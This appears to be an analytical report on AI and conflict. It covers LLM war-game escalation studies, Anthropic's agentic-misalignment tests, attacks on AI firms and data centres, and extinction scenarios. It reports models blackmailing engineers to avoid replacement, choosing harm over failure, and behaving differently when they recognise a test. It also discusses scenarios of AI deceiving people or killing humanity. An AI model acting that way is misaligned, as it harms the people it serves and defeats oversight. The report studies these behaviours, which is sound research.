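GPT-5.2 was tested in all three recent experiments. It launched in nearly every run of Touchent's game, reached Payne's nuclear threshold in 64 per cent of its games, and recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These results differ too much for a single "escalation rate" to mean much. Jensen and colleagues asked one-off questions, which leave no time for a crisis to build, and did not promise victory to whoever went furthest.

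The details of a question also affected the answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since some countries do plan to threaten nuclear use early. With added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the rate rose by 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM. The rate did not clearly change for the other five models.

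Jensen and colleagues asked the models each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of crisis questions. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more warlike or less consistent than experts.

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) applied the same approach to ordinary invasions. GPT-4o-mini played the leader of a nuclear-armed power and rated how ready it was to invade on a scale from 0 to 100. Chupilkin wrote 128 versions of each of five crises, one for each combination of high and low values of seven factors, and ran each version 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers. The average rating was 35, and about a fifth were above 50.

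Strong public support at home raised the score by 26 points, and a good chance of victory raised it by 23. High civilian deaths lowered it by only 6, less than international condemnation did. But the comparison was between at least 10,000 civilian deaths and up to 5,000, so even the "low" version could involve thousands. Comparing many deaths with none might have shown a larger effect.

Chupilkin repeated one of the crises with four other models, whose average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A closing window of opportunity, the usual motive for preventive war, barely affected GPT-4o-mini but added 19 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. That model was also less willing to invade when victory was likely, so Chupilkin wonders whether it had understood the scenario.

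### Threatening a model with replacement

In theory, an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to resist being switched off. Anthropic tested for this before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In the company's account, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer.

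Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* then tested 16 models from various developers in similar positions at fictional companies. Each model had a goal and access to sensitive information. In some versions the model faced replacement, and in others its goal conflicted with the company's new plans. All 16 models used blackmail at least some of the time, according to the news summary *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*. The blog post *Do AI Models Act Like Insider Threats?* (2025) reports a rate of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4, or 84 per cent if the scenario did not use human-like names. In the most extreme scenarios, models took actions that could have led to someone's death.

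The researchers had deliberately left the models no acceptable way to reach their goals. In that situation the models "consistently chose harm over failure", in Anthropic's words, though they preferred an acceptable way when one was available. At the time the company knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

The 96 per cent rate therefore applies only to cornered models and does not measure how often models are cornered. If this happened with one user in a million, a model that resorted to blackmail at that rate would still produce 960 cases among a billion users. The LessWrong essay *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends tests of this kind. Like car crash tests, they are useful even though the situations they simulate may be rare.

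A more specific complaint is that the instructions prompted the behavior. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi describes a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. One reply in the discussion was that this is still worrying, because people who set up AI systems for ordinary work will write careless lines too. Both points can be true, in which case the experiment is weak evidence that models value their own survival, and better evidence that an ordinary-sounding instruction can make them act as if they did.

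### Role-play and knowing that it is a test

The scenario of a threatened employee who discovers the boss's affair resembles the plot of a thriller, and a language model may simply continue the story. League and Dawson saw something like this in a set of Napoleonic war games, where the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of how the war was going. Payne also assigned personalities to the leaders in his simulation. One briefing described a risk-taker known for unpredictable and dramatic gestures, and Gemini, playing that leader, wrote about using unpredictability as a tool.

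If a model controls a real email account or a real weapon, whether it "means" what it does makes little difference to the victim, but it matters more for predicting what the model will do. A model that is acting out a story will fight when the situation resembles a war story, whatever it stands to gain, so the bargaining models of war would predict its behaviour poorly.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or do what the testers seem to want. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that it blackmailed merely because the testers seemed to want it to. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect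 what drives its actions.

The same figures complicate tests of newer models, because a low rate of misbehaviour may mean that a model is safer or only that it is better at spotting tests. In later work published on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic acknowledges that a model may act differently if it recognises an evaluation. The company searched for scenarios in which models would fail, and often tailored the details to the model it was working on. It therefore offers its failure rates only as rough estimates and warns against using them to rank models, since a low rate may mean that it did not find the scenarios in which that model fails.

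The blackmail was also a response to an immediate threat, so it was closer to a pre-emptive strike than to preventive war. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic suggests that a model might also act against a person or group who could threaten it later. That would be harder to test, because the model would have to look far ahead and act before anyone had threatened it.

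### From single episodes to organised war

The war games are closer in scale to war than the blackmail tests, but the AI in them fights for a human country. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI, which kept up the pressure on them and influenced the course of the crisis, but did so in pursuit of Russia's priorities. These games are therefore more direct evidence about AI in wars between states than about war between humans and machines.

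The experiments do show that models have some of the skills a machine enemy would need. In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low. Once it was choosing nuclear-level actions, it usually went further than it had announced. Models also reasoned like rising and declining powers, and argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. But Payne had supplied part of that argument by telling a rising power in its instructions that its opportunity might not come again.

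The blackmail tests have the opposite limitation. The AI acts for its own ends, or appears to, but it is one system using one secret against one person. To fight a war, many systems would have to adopt a common aim, keep themselves supplied with electricity and computing power, and carry on after losses, which none of these experiments tested.

These experiments offer some evidence about whether copies of a model would stick together. In the games run by Rivera and colleagues, all eight countries were copies of the same model, but they armed against one another and sometimes attacked. When Claude played against itself in Payne's tournament, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one copy had won by the seventh. Copies therefore do not automatically take the same side, at least when people have assigned them to different sides. Jensen and colleagues' results from repeated questioning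 suggest that copies might not even agree on whether to fight, although they might settle on a common answer if they could talk to one another.

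## Violence over AI so far, and attacks on data centres

No AI system has fought a war, but people have begun to attack data centres, officials who support new ones, and the leaders of AI companies. Attacks by civilians have been few and small. Armies have done far more damage by bombing data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia during wars that were not about AI.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

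There was little violence over AI before 2026. *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), a forecast by the risk consultancy RANE, found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on sites such as data centres, but expected AI to feed existing extremist ideologies and create new ones. Protesters burned a data centre in Kathmandu in 2025, disrupting internet access across Nepal. It was not an AI data centre, and The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, links the protests to inequality, corruption and unemployment.

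On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, and left a note reading "no data centers". Gibson had supported a plan to build a data centre in a residential neighbourhood, according to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). The only stated motive is the note, which gives no reason for the objection. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

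Four days later a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set a gate alight. Less than an hour later, prosecutors say, the same man tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The accused is Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, police found him with a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and asked others to join him (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). In his writings he had warned of "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026).

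Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges, the heavier of which carries 5 to 20 years in prison. He also faces state charges including attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July, the judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

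On 12 April police arrested two people over a shot apparently fired from a car outside Altman's home. Police held the pair on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, then released them. Prosecutors had filed no formal charges when Metro Weekly (2026) covered the case later that month. The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) noted that the police statement mentioned neither Altman nor a motive. There is therefore no good reason yet to count the incident as violence over AI, although some headlines treated it as a second attack on Altman. In September vandals struck AI premises in Montreal.

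Threats are much more common than attacks. The Soufan Center surveyed anti-AI posts online and found a small but growing number that were violent. These most often threatened to sabotage data centres, and some of the most menacing concerned local decisions about where to build them. Some people posted support for the attacker after the attack on Altman's home, though far fewer than after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024. The survey gives no totals, so it is hard to tell how fast the threats are growing.

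### Extinction, jobs and local objections as motives

Fear of extinction is the alleged motive only in the attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters. In one respect it is the most dangerous motive, because someone certain that AI will kill everybody can regard almost any killing as self-defence. De Garis gave his Terrans the same reasoning. But organisations that share the fear have rejected that conclusion. Moreno-Gama had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development and often posted in its online forum, but that group and many others distanced themselves from the attack.

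The FBI calls the attack planned and targeted, while the defence calls it the product of a mental health crisis. Both could be true, since a person in psychosis can still plan an attack and write a manifesto. If the defence is right, the case is weaker evidence that the argument for violence persuades mentally healthy people.

People have made threats over lost work, but none of the April attackers is known to have given it as a reason. In its 2025 survey, The Soufan Center found that one of the most common themes in online discussions hostile to data centres was a call to destroy them before they destroyed people's livelihoods. It added that people's beliefs about AI and jobs may matter more than AI's actual effect on employment. That would make this motive hard to predict.

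Most local opponents of data centres complain about polluted water, higher electricity bills, constant noise and the small number of jobs the buildings provide. They need not hold any view about AI. Their objection is the easiest to satisfy because a council can refuse the project or move it, whereas it can do nothing to reassure a person who expects human extinction. The councillors who make the decision are at risk of violence because their addresses are public, they usually have no guards, and they may live a few streets from the people angriest about the result.

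Data centres also face opposition abroad. Malaysia had its first protest at a data centre construction site in February 2026. In the Spanish region of Aragon, where American companies have built a cluster of data centres, opponents have gone to court. The Soufan Center finds that they blame elected officials more than the companies.

### Whether fear of AI will become a terrorist cause

Whether these incidents count as terrorism depends on their purpose. The federal prosecutor in San Francisco said the government would treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change policy or coerce officials. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, by Byman and McCabe (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a similar test. It defines terrorism as violence or threats by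 non-state actors that aim at a political goal and a wide psychological effect. By that definition, the Indianapolis shooting probably qualifies because of the note, but the shot outside Altman's home does not unless a political motive emerges.

CSIS counted about 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States between 1994 and mid-2025, or about 24 a year. One or two incidents over AI are a small part of that total, but a new cause can start with only a few incidents. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how other terrorist causes emerged.

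The Indianapolis shooting also fits a type of violence that was already common. Among Americans who plotted or carried out attacks in 2025 with a specific target in mind, 33 per cent chose police or other emergency workers and 21 per cent chose public officials or figures, according to ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026). Some violence over data centres may therefore be ordinary hostility to officials, prompted by a new issue.

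Yannick Veilleux-Lepage looks for the causes in how society is adopting AI. His report *Beyond Misuse*, which the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published in April 2026, argues that researchers have studied how terrorists use AI but have neglected how AI creates grievances. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026) sets out his three sources of grievance:

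- economic losses, which may now reach office workers and graduates as well as manual workers;
- distrust of governments that either fail to control AI or use it against people;
- harm to personal life, from isolation to an injury that an AI system caused directly.

In his account, two conditions make each of these worse. When an AI system contributes to a harmful decision, responsibility may be spread over so many people that the victim can't find anyone to hold to account. And AI spreads faster than courts, regulators and legislatures adapt, so people come to believe that complaining to them is useless. He calls that belief the most consistent precondition in classical theories of violence.

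Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to switch to easier targets as executives hire more guards, such as a company's researchers or the local politicians who approved a data centre. Companies are spending more on protection. SpaceX disclosed that it paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in a year, twice as much as two years before, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*. But the attack on the Indianapolis councillor is unlikely to have been a substitute for the one on Altman, because it happened first and a local dispute is enough to explain it.

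Jordyn Abrams wrote *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. It distinguishes extremists whose final aim is to destroy a technology, or all industry, from those who use hostility to technology to advance another cause. The first group includes followers of Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who argued that the industrial system was beyond human control. The second includes eco-fascists and some anarchists. Abrams argues that social media posts can lead people towards either kind of extremism.

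Abrams also cites a study in which Americans who feared technology more were more likely to support political violence. This is a correlation, and people who are frightened or angry in general might well score high on both questions. Telling a researcher that violence can be justified is also very different from committing it.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, governments could prevent violence by making someone answerable for harm that AI causes, but if online propaganda matters more, they would do better to watch for people being drawn in by it. The Altman case gives Abrams some support, since The Soufan Center traces the accused's posts from an interest in AI safety, through fear of extinction, to praise for martyrdom. The note in Indianapolis fits Veilleux-Lepage's description of a local official who stands in for a larger grievance. Two cases are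 too few to show which account is right. The Counter Extremism Project adds that two incidents do not amount to a movement, and that opposition to AI has no single ideology or organisation behind it.

Watching for propaganda also carries risks. Researchers quoted by AlterNet warn that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters, or silencing reasonable calls for regulation, could backfire. Veilleux-Lepage's theory explains this, because a critic whom the police treat as an extremist has new evidence that the lawful routes are closed. The warning is an inference from older movements, since no government has yet cracked down on critics of AI on a large scale. Lawful routes do not stop everyone from turning to violence, as Moreno-Gama belonged to a lawful campaign before the attack. But police depend on tips from people in those campaigns to learn about the next such person, and those people are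 less likely to call if they are under suspicion themselves.

### How far this is from civil war

The American attacks of April 2026 killed nobody, but the usual threshold for civil war is 1,000 battle deaths. Terrorism of all kinds killed 31 people in the United States in 2025, in 40 attacks, according to the CSIS figures in WaterISAC's *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*. At that rate, terrorism would take about 32 years to kill 1,000 people, and those would still not be battle deaths, because they would not come from fighting between organised forces.

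Lack of organisation is a bigger obstacle to civil war over AI than lack of fighters. An insurgency may need only a few hundred fighters, and a large country could easily contain that many people willing to use violence over AI. To wage a civil war, they would have to find one another, obey common leaders, obtain weapons and evade the police. The document that police found on Moreno-Gama invited others to join a movement, and the response was some approving messages online.

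There have been few violent incidents over AI so far, but the number could rise next year. The Swing riots of 1830, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines, spread across southern England within months. They never came close to civil war, which suggests that a wave of attacks on data centres is much more likely than a civil war over AI.

### The peaceful dispute over slowing or banning advanced AI

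Nearly all opposition to AI has been lawful. By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups in 42 American states were opposing data centre projects, according to the research firm Data Center Watch. The Soufan Center expects local elections to become their main means of opposition.

In 2026 a national dispute arose over the most advanced AI systems, and people inside the industry started much of it. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown.

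Amodei proposed legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. This wait would slow the sudden jumps in power that encourage preventive war, though two or three months is a short time to renegotiate anything. Amodei opposes a general halt to development.

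The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would prohibit superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

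Others think even Amodei's plan goes too far. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The criticism has some merit, because established firms can afford inspections more easily than new ones, but the inspections could still be useful.

These proposals may reduce the risk of violence even if none of them passes. They give people who fear extinction something to campaign for, and a bill in Congress makes it harder to argue that nobody in power is listening. A long run of failures could increase the risk.

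### Whether the division matches de Garis's two camps

Events so far resemble parts of de Garis's account of the Terrans, the camp that wants to forbid godlike machines. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is close to a Terran programme, and the document in the Altman case contained the Terran argument for killing. As de Garis predicted, people began to quarrel over such machines well before any existed.

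Cosmists, who want such machines built, are much harder to find. Amodei runs a company that builds some of the world's most capable systems and is asking the government for power to stop it. The employees who signed the July letter are in a similar position, as de Garis was. Sacks's objection is about competition between companies, not a duty to create superior beings. Local campaigners don't fit either camp, since many would presumably not object to a data centre a thousand miles away.

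These positions could still become partisan. Both sponsors of the ban are on the left, and Sacks advises a Republican president. But data centres face opposition in 42 states, which must include many that vote Republican, so local opposition comes from voters of both parties. As long as it does, a politician who made AI a partisan cause would be attacking some of their own voters.

### Data centres as targets in war

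Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) describes this as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in mid-September, and Ukraine attacked Russian ones in October.

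| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 March** | Iran | Two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain | In September Amazon still could not restore access to data at two of them |
| **25 September** | Russia | A Datagroup data centre in Kyiv | Damage, but the company said its services kept running from backup sites |
| **26 September** | Russia | A Cosmonova data centre in Kyiv | Shutdown, which interrupted several television channels |
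| **8–18 October** | Ukraine | Three Yandex data centres, Sberbank's AI hub and a VKontakte data centre | Lasting disruption to banking, ride-hailing, cloud services and AI chatbots |

The attackers said they had military reasons. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had struck the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported the enemy, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing. Russia's defence ministry also said that it had hit data centres used by Ukraine's armed forces, according to *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such claims are difficult to check because one building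 can serve both an army and a bank. For the same reason, RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* accepts that attacking these shared sites can make strategic sense.

The Datagroup centre was in an office building in Kyiv, and the attack on that district on 25 September killed at least three civilians and injured seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

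The Russian losses are the best evidence of how vulnerable AI infrastructure is. Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, had six data centres and had rehearsed for the loss of one. Ukraine hit three within four days, including the site that housed two of the company's three supercomputers, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). Planning for accidents is a poor guide to planning for war, because an enemy can choose to attack several sites in the same week. If accidents disabled each of six sites in one week out of a hundred, independently of the others, at least three would be out of action together in only about one week in 50,000.

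Most experts expected the repairs to take months or years. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, thought the strikes had put the country far behind in AI. He is a critic of the government, and Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte have disclosed little about the damage, so the size of the setback is uncertain.

Spare copies made a large difference. Datagroup stayed in operation by switching to other sites, and Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied countries. Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, which left them more exposed. A hostile AI could also protect itself by keeping copies abroad. But copies preserve only the data and the program, not the chips, so bombing data centres could still deprive a surviving AI of most of its computing power.

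The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that the United States and China gain some protection from having most of their data centres inside their own borders, though it warns against relying on a few dozen huge sites. Russia is larger than either, but its size was a disadvantage because it did not have enough air defences to cover the country. The United States has little spare capacity to replace what it might lose in a war, according to experts cited in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026).

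These attacks remove one doubt about the proposal to stop a race to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. States have shown that they can wreck data centres and are willing to, even when the owner is a nuclear power. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and it struck Russia, which has thousands. But the two countries had been at war for more than four years and were already bombing power stations and oil refineries, so attacking data centres was a small further step. A peacetime strike by China on an American data centre, or by the United States on a Chinese one, would start a war. Also, none of the attackers of 2026 was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

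The strikes weaken the hope that enemies will treat data centres as off limits. Ukraine's attacks closely followed Russia's and look like retaliation in kind. Such retaliation can lead to a shared limit if both sides conclude that sparing the other's sites would protect their own, but in the autumn of 2026 each side kept finding new sites to hit.

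## Could such a war kill everyone? Feasibility studies, scenarios and expert estimates

Drones can wreck a data centre, but exterminating both humans and machines would take far more destruction. Even a good reason to expect conflict between them is not enough to expect extinction, because the conflict would have to become a war, and the war would have to kill most of humanity and then destroy both the survivors and the machines.

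The table uses invented figures to show how quickly the chances fall. Each answer assumes that all the earlier answers were yes.

| Question | Chance of yes | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| **Would people and machines come into conflict?** | 50% | 50% |
| **Would the conflict become a large, sustained war?** | 20% | 10% |
| **Would the war kill most people?** | 10% | 1% |
| **Would it destroy both humanity and the machines?** | 5% | 0.05% |

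The result is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent. Doubling the last three answers would raise it eightfold, to 0.4 per cent, so modest disagreements at each step produce a large one in the result.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also understate the danger, because whatever makes one step likely may make the others likely too. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will turn out so dangerous that each of four steps is 90 per cent likely, and that otherwise each step is 10 per cent likely. Each step is then 18 per cent likely on average, and multiplying the four averages together gives about 0.1 per cent. The correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9⁴ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or about 6.6 per cent. If a war had already killed most people, the machines would probably be very dangerous, so the remaining steps would be likely too.

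Killing most people is also very different from killing everyone. If 99 per cent of 8 billion people died, 80 million would be left, nearly as many as live in Germany.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report of May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

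They looked at nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate. Nuclear weapons seemed the least likely to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The team considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war: governments could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could take control of the weapons itself. None seemed a plausible route to extinction, though all could lead to a catastrophe.

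The team did think a pandemic could plausibly threaten extinction. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand would be enough to revive the species. Isolated communities would also cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, so an AI would have to find and kill them some other way. The team could not say whether this was likely, but did not rule it out.

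The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about. Someone would have to produce these gases on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

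Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. They also concluded that none of these extinctions could happen by accident, but thought that somebody might one day build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

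These requirements fit a secret plot better than a war. An open war would warn people, who could close borders, guard factories and scatter. But war would make some of the requirements easier to meet, because governments would be building weapons quickly, using them on one another and perhaps handing them over to AI. RAND mostly considers each method separately, though it accepts that a capable attacker might combine several, and that a small surviving population might not withstand the next natural disaster.

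Vermeer argues against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and extinction is a highly uncertain danger. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve disease surveillance and fund research on AI safety. Those measures make sense on almost any view. The argument against a halt is weaker, since it depends on how likely extinction is, which the study does not estimate.

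The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that an AI more capable than the researchers would not be limited to their three methods. It also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. The group argues that an AI that had gained control in this way could exterminate people at any later time.

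The Rotterdam figure is too low, because it leaves out the more than 2,000 soldiers the Netherlands had already lost in five days of fighting a stronger army. Including them raises the share of the population killed only to about 0.04 per cent, so the example still shows that a country can surrender after losing very few of its people. This is a reason not to treat RAND's study as a verdict on AI risk as a whole, which RAND did not set out to give. It also makes a war of extermination look less likely, because an AI that could win by frightening people into surrender would have little reason to fight until nobody was left.

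### Critch and Tsimerman's five stories

RAND started with the methods of killing and asked what obstacles they faced, while Critch and Tsimerman start with nearly everyone dead and ask who, if anyone, meant to kill. Their five categories run from nobody to the AI itself, and a case that fits several goes under the first that applies. The killer need not have wanted everyone dead. A company that releases a weapon against its enemies and kills almost all of humanity counts as having intended to kill, much as a murderer who hits the wrong person is still a murderer.

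The five categories logically cover every possible case, since any killing is either intended or not, but this doesn't show which category is likely. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates and deliberately propose no remedies.

Their story of robotics companies at war with their own governments depends on politics as much as on technology. One political party sides with the companies and the other with the traditional arms industry, so legislatures cannot pass a law. Company employees who still trust the government resign, leaving those most hostile to it. One company secretly prepares a pathogen and finally releases it in desperation when a government attacks a different firm.

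The political part of the story is more believable than the ending. Parties do take opposite sides on new questions, and organisations do become more extreme when moderates leave. But the company would have had more bargaining power before it released the disease than afterwards, and the story doesn't explain why governments whose people were dying would refuse a vaccine.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories for readers who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. A good scenario can answer that question with a series of steps that are possible and consistent with one another. It can also show where somebody could have stepped in, as the legislatures could have here, but it cannot show that the steps are likely. Detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told, because every detail has to happen. A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely if the earlier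 ones have happened, has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. This doesn't make extinction unlikely, because many other stories could end the same way.

None of the five stories is detailed enough to refute RAND's hypothesis that no convincing scenario existed. The company story ends with most people dead, which RAND would not count as extinction, and leaves out what happens to the rest. None of the five describes the machines dying out as well. In two, machines clearly go on without people, and in the story about states, drones keep fighting as the human population dies.

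### When dependence on people protects them

If humanity vanished tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop running. Most power stations would shut down without operators or fuel deliveries, and data centres usually store only enough fuel to run backup generators for a few days. Nobody would replace failed chips. RAND's report describes the same problem for an AI that spread a disease. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI relied on "would almost certainly shut down", as quoted by The Sociable.

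An AI that wants to survive, or must survive to reach its goal, therefore has a strong reason not to exterminate people. The less it could produce without them (the lower its θ in Mohseni's model), the stronger that reason is. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* cheerfully argues that a superintelligence would have no cause to get rid of such cheap and willing help, since people already mine the minerals, compete to spend trillions of dollars on AI and work late to improve it. The argument holds only while people remain cheaper than robots.

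Even then, an AI that needs people does not need all of them. If 50 million workers could keep its mines, power stations and chip factories going, it would still have enough after a war that killed more than 99 per cent of humanity. Finding and keeping the right 50 million during the war would be hard, because modern industry depends on suppliers in many countries. But the AI's need for workers protects humanity from extinction far more than it protects any particular person from being killed.

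An AI could also be reckless, or mistaken about what it needs, as Čapek's Robots were. An AI that expected its owner to delete it anyway would lose little by destroying everything, including itself. And if automated weapons retaliated against one another faster than anyone could stop them, nobody would have weighed the consequences.

How far ahead an AI looks also matters. Suppose it has its own solar power but cannot make chips, and a tenth of its remaining chips fail each year. It would have 90 per cent of its chips after one year, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty. An AI that needs only a year to finish its task could accept those losses, but one with a project that will take centuries could not.

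An AI that depended on people might wait to kill them until it no longer needed them. In the last of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, the ruling machines keep the surviving humans comfortable while secretly building a robot workforce, then kill the humans once the robots can run the economy. The machines' dependence on people may also encourage people to attack first. Humans can live without AI, so a war that destroyed every machine need not destroy humanity, although hospitals and power grids that had come to rely on AI would suffer. People who expected the machines to become self-sufficient would expect to lose this advantage, which is the usual motive for preventive war.

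These points make mutual extermination the hardest outcome to reach. If RAND is right that an AI must outlast its human maintainers to hunt down the last survivors, an AI that still depended on people would break down before it finished, and some people would live. An AI that could kill everyone would also be able to survive without them. Both sides would die only if the machines could run long enough to kill the last people but not sustain themselves afterward, or if the damage they had done, such as a ruined climate, went on killing people after the machines had stopped.

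### The largest survey of AI researchers

Surveys record what experts believe about the danger, but the experts don't have to explain how it would come about. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked four questions that covered extinction. Almost everyone answered a general one about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The 2024 preprint of the same title gives the fullest figures for those three.

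| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction** | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| **AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment** | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| **The same, within the next 100 years** | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| **Inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or such disempowerment** | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

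The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Later writers pick different numbers from this table and often drop the word "disempowerment". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4 per cent as the mean estimate of extinction within a century. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, news headlines in January 2024 reported a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Yet somebody who expected machines to take over peacefully and look after people for ever could have given a high answer to any of the three direct questions.

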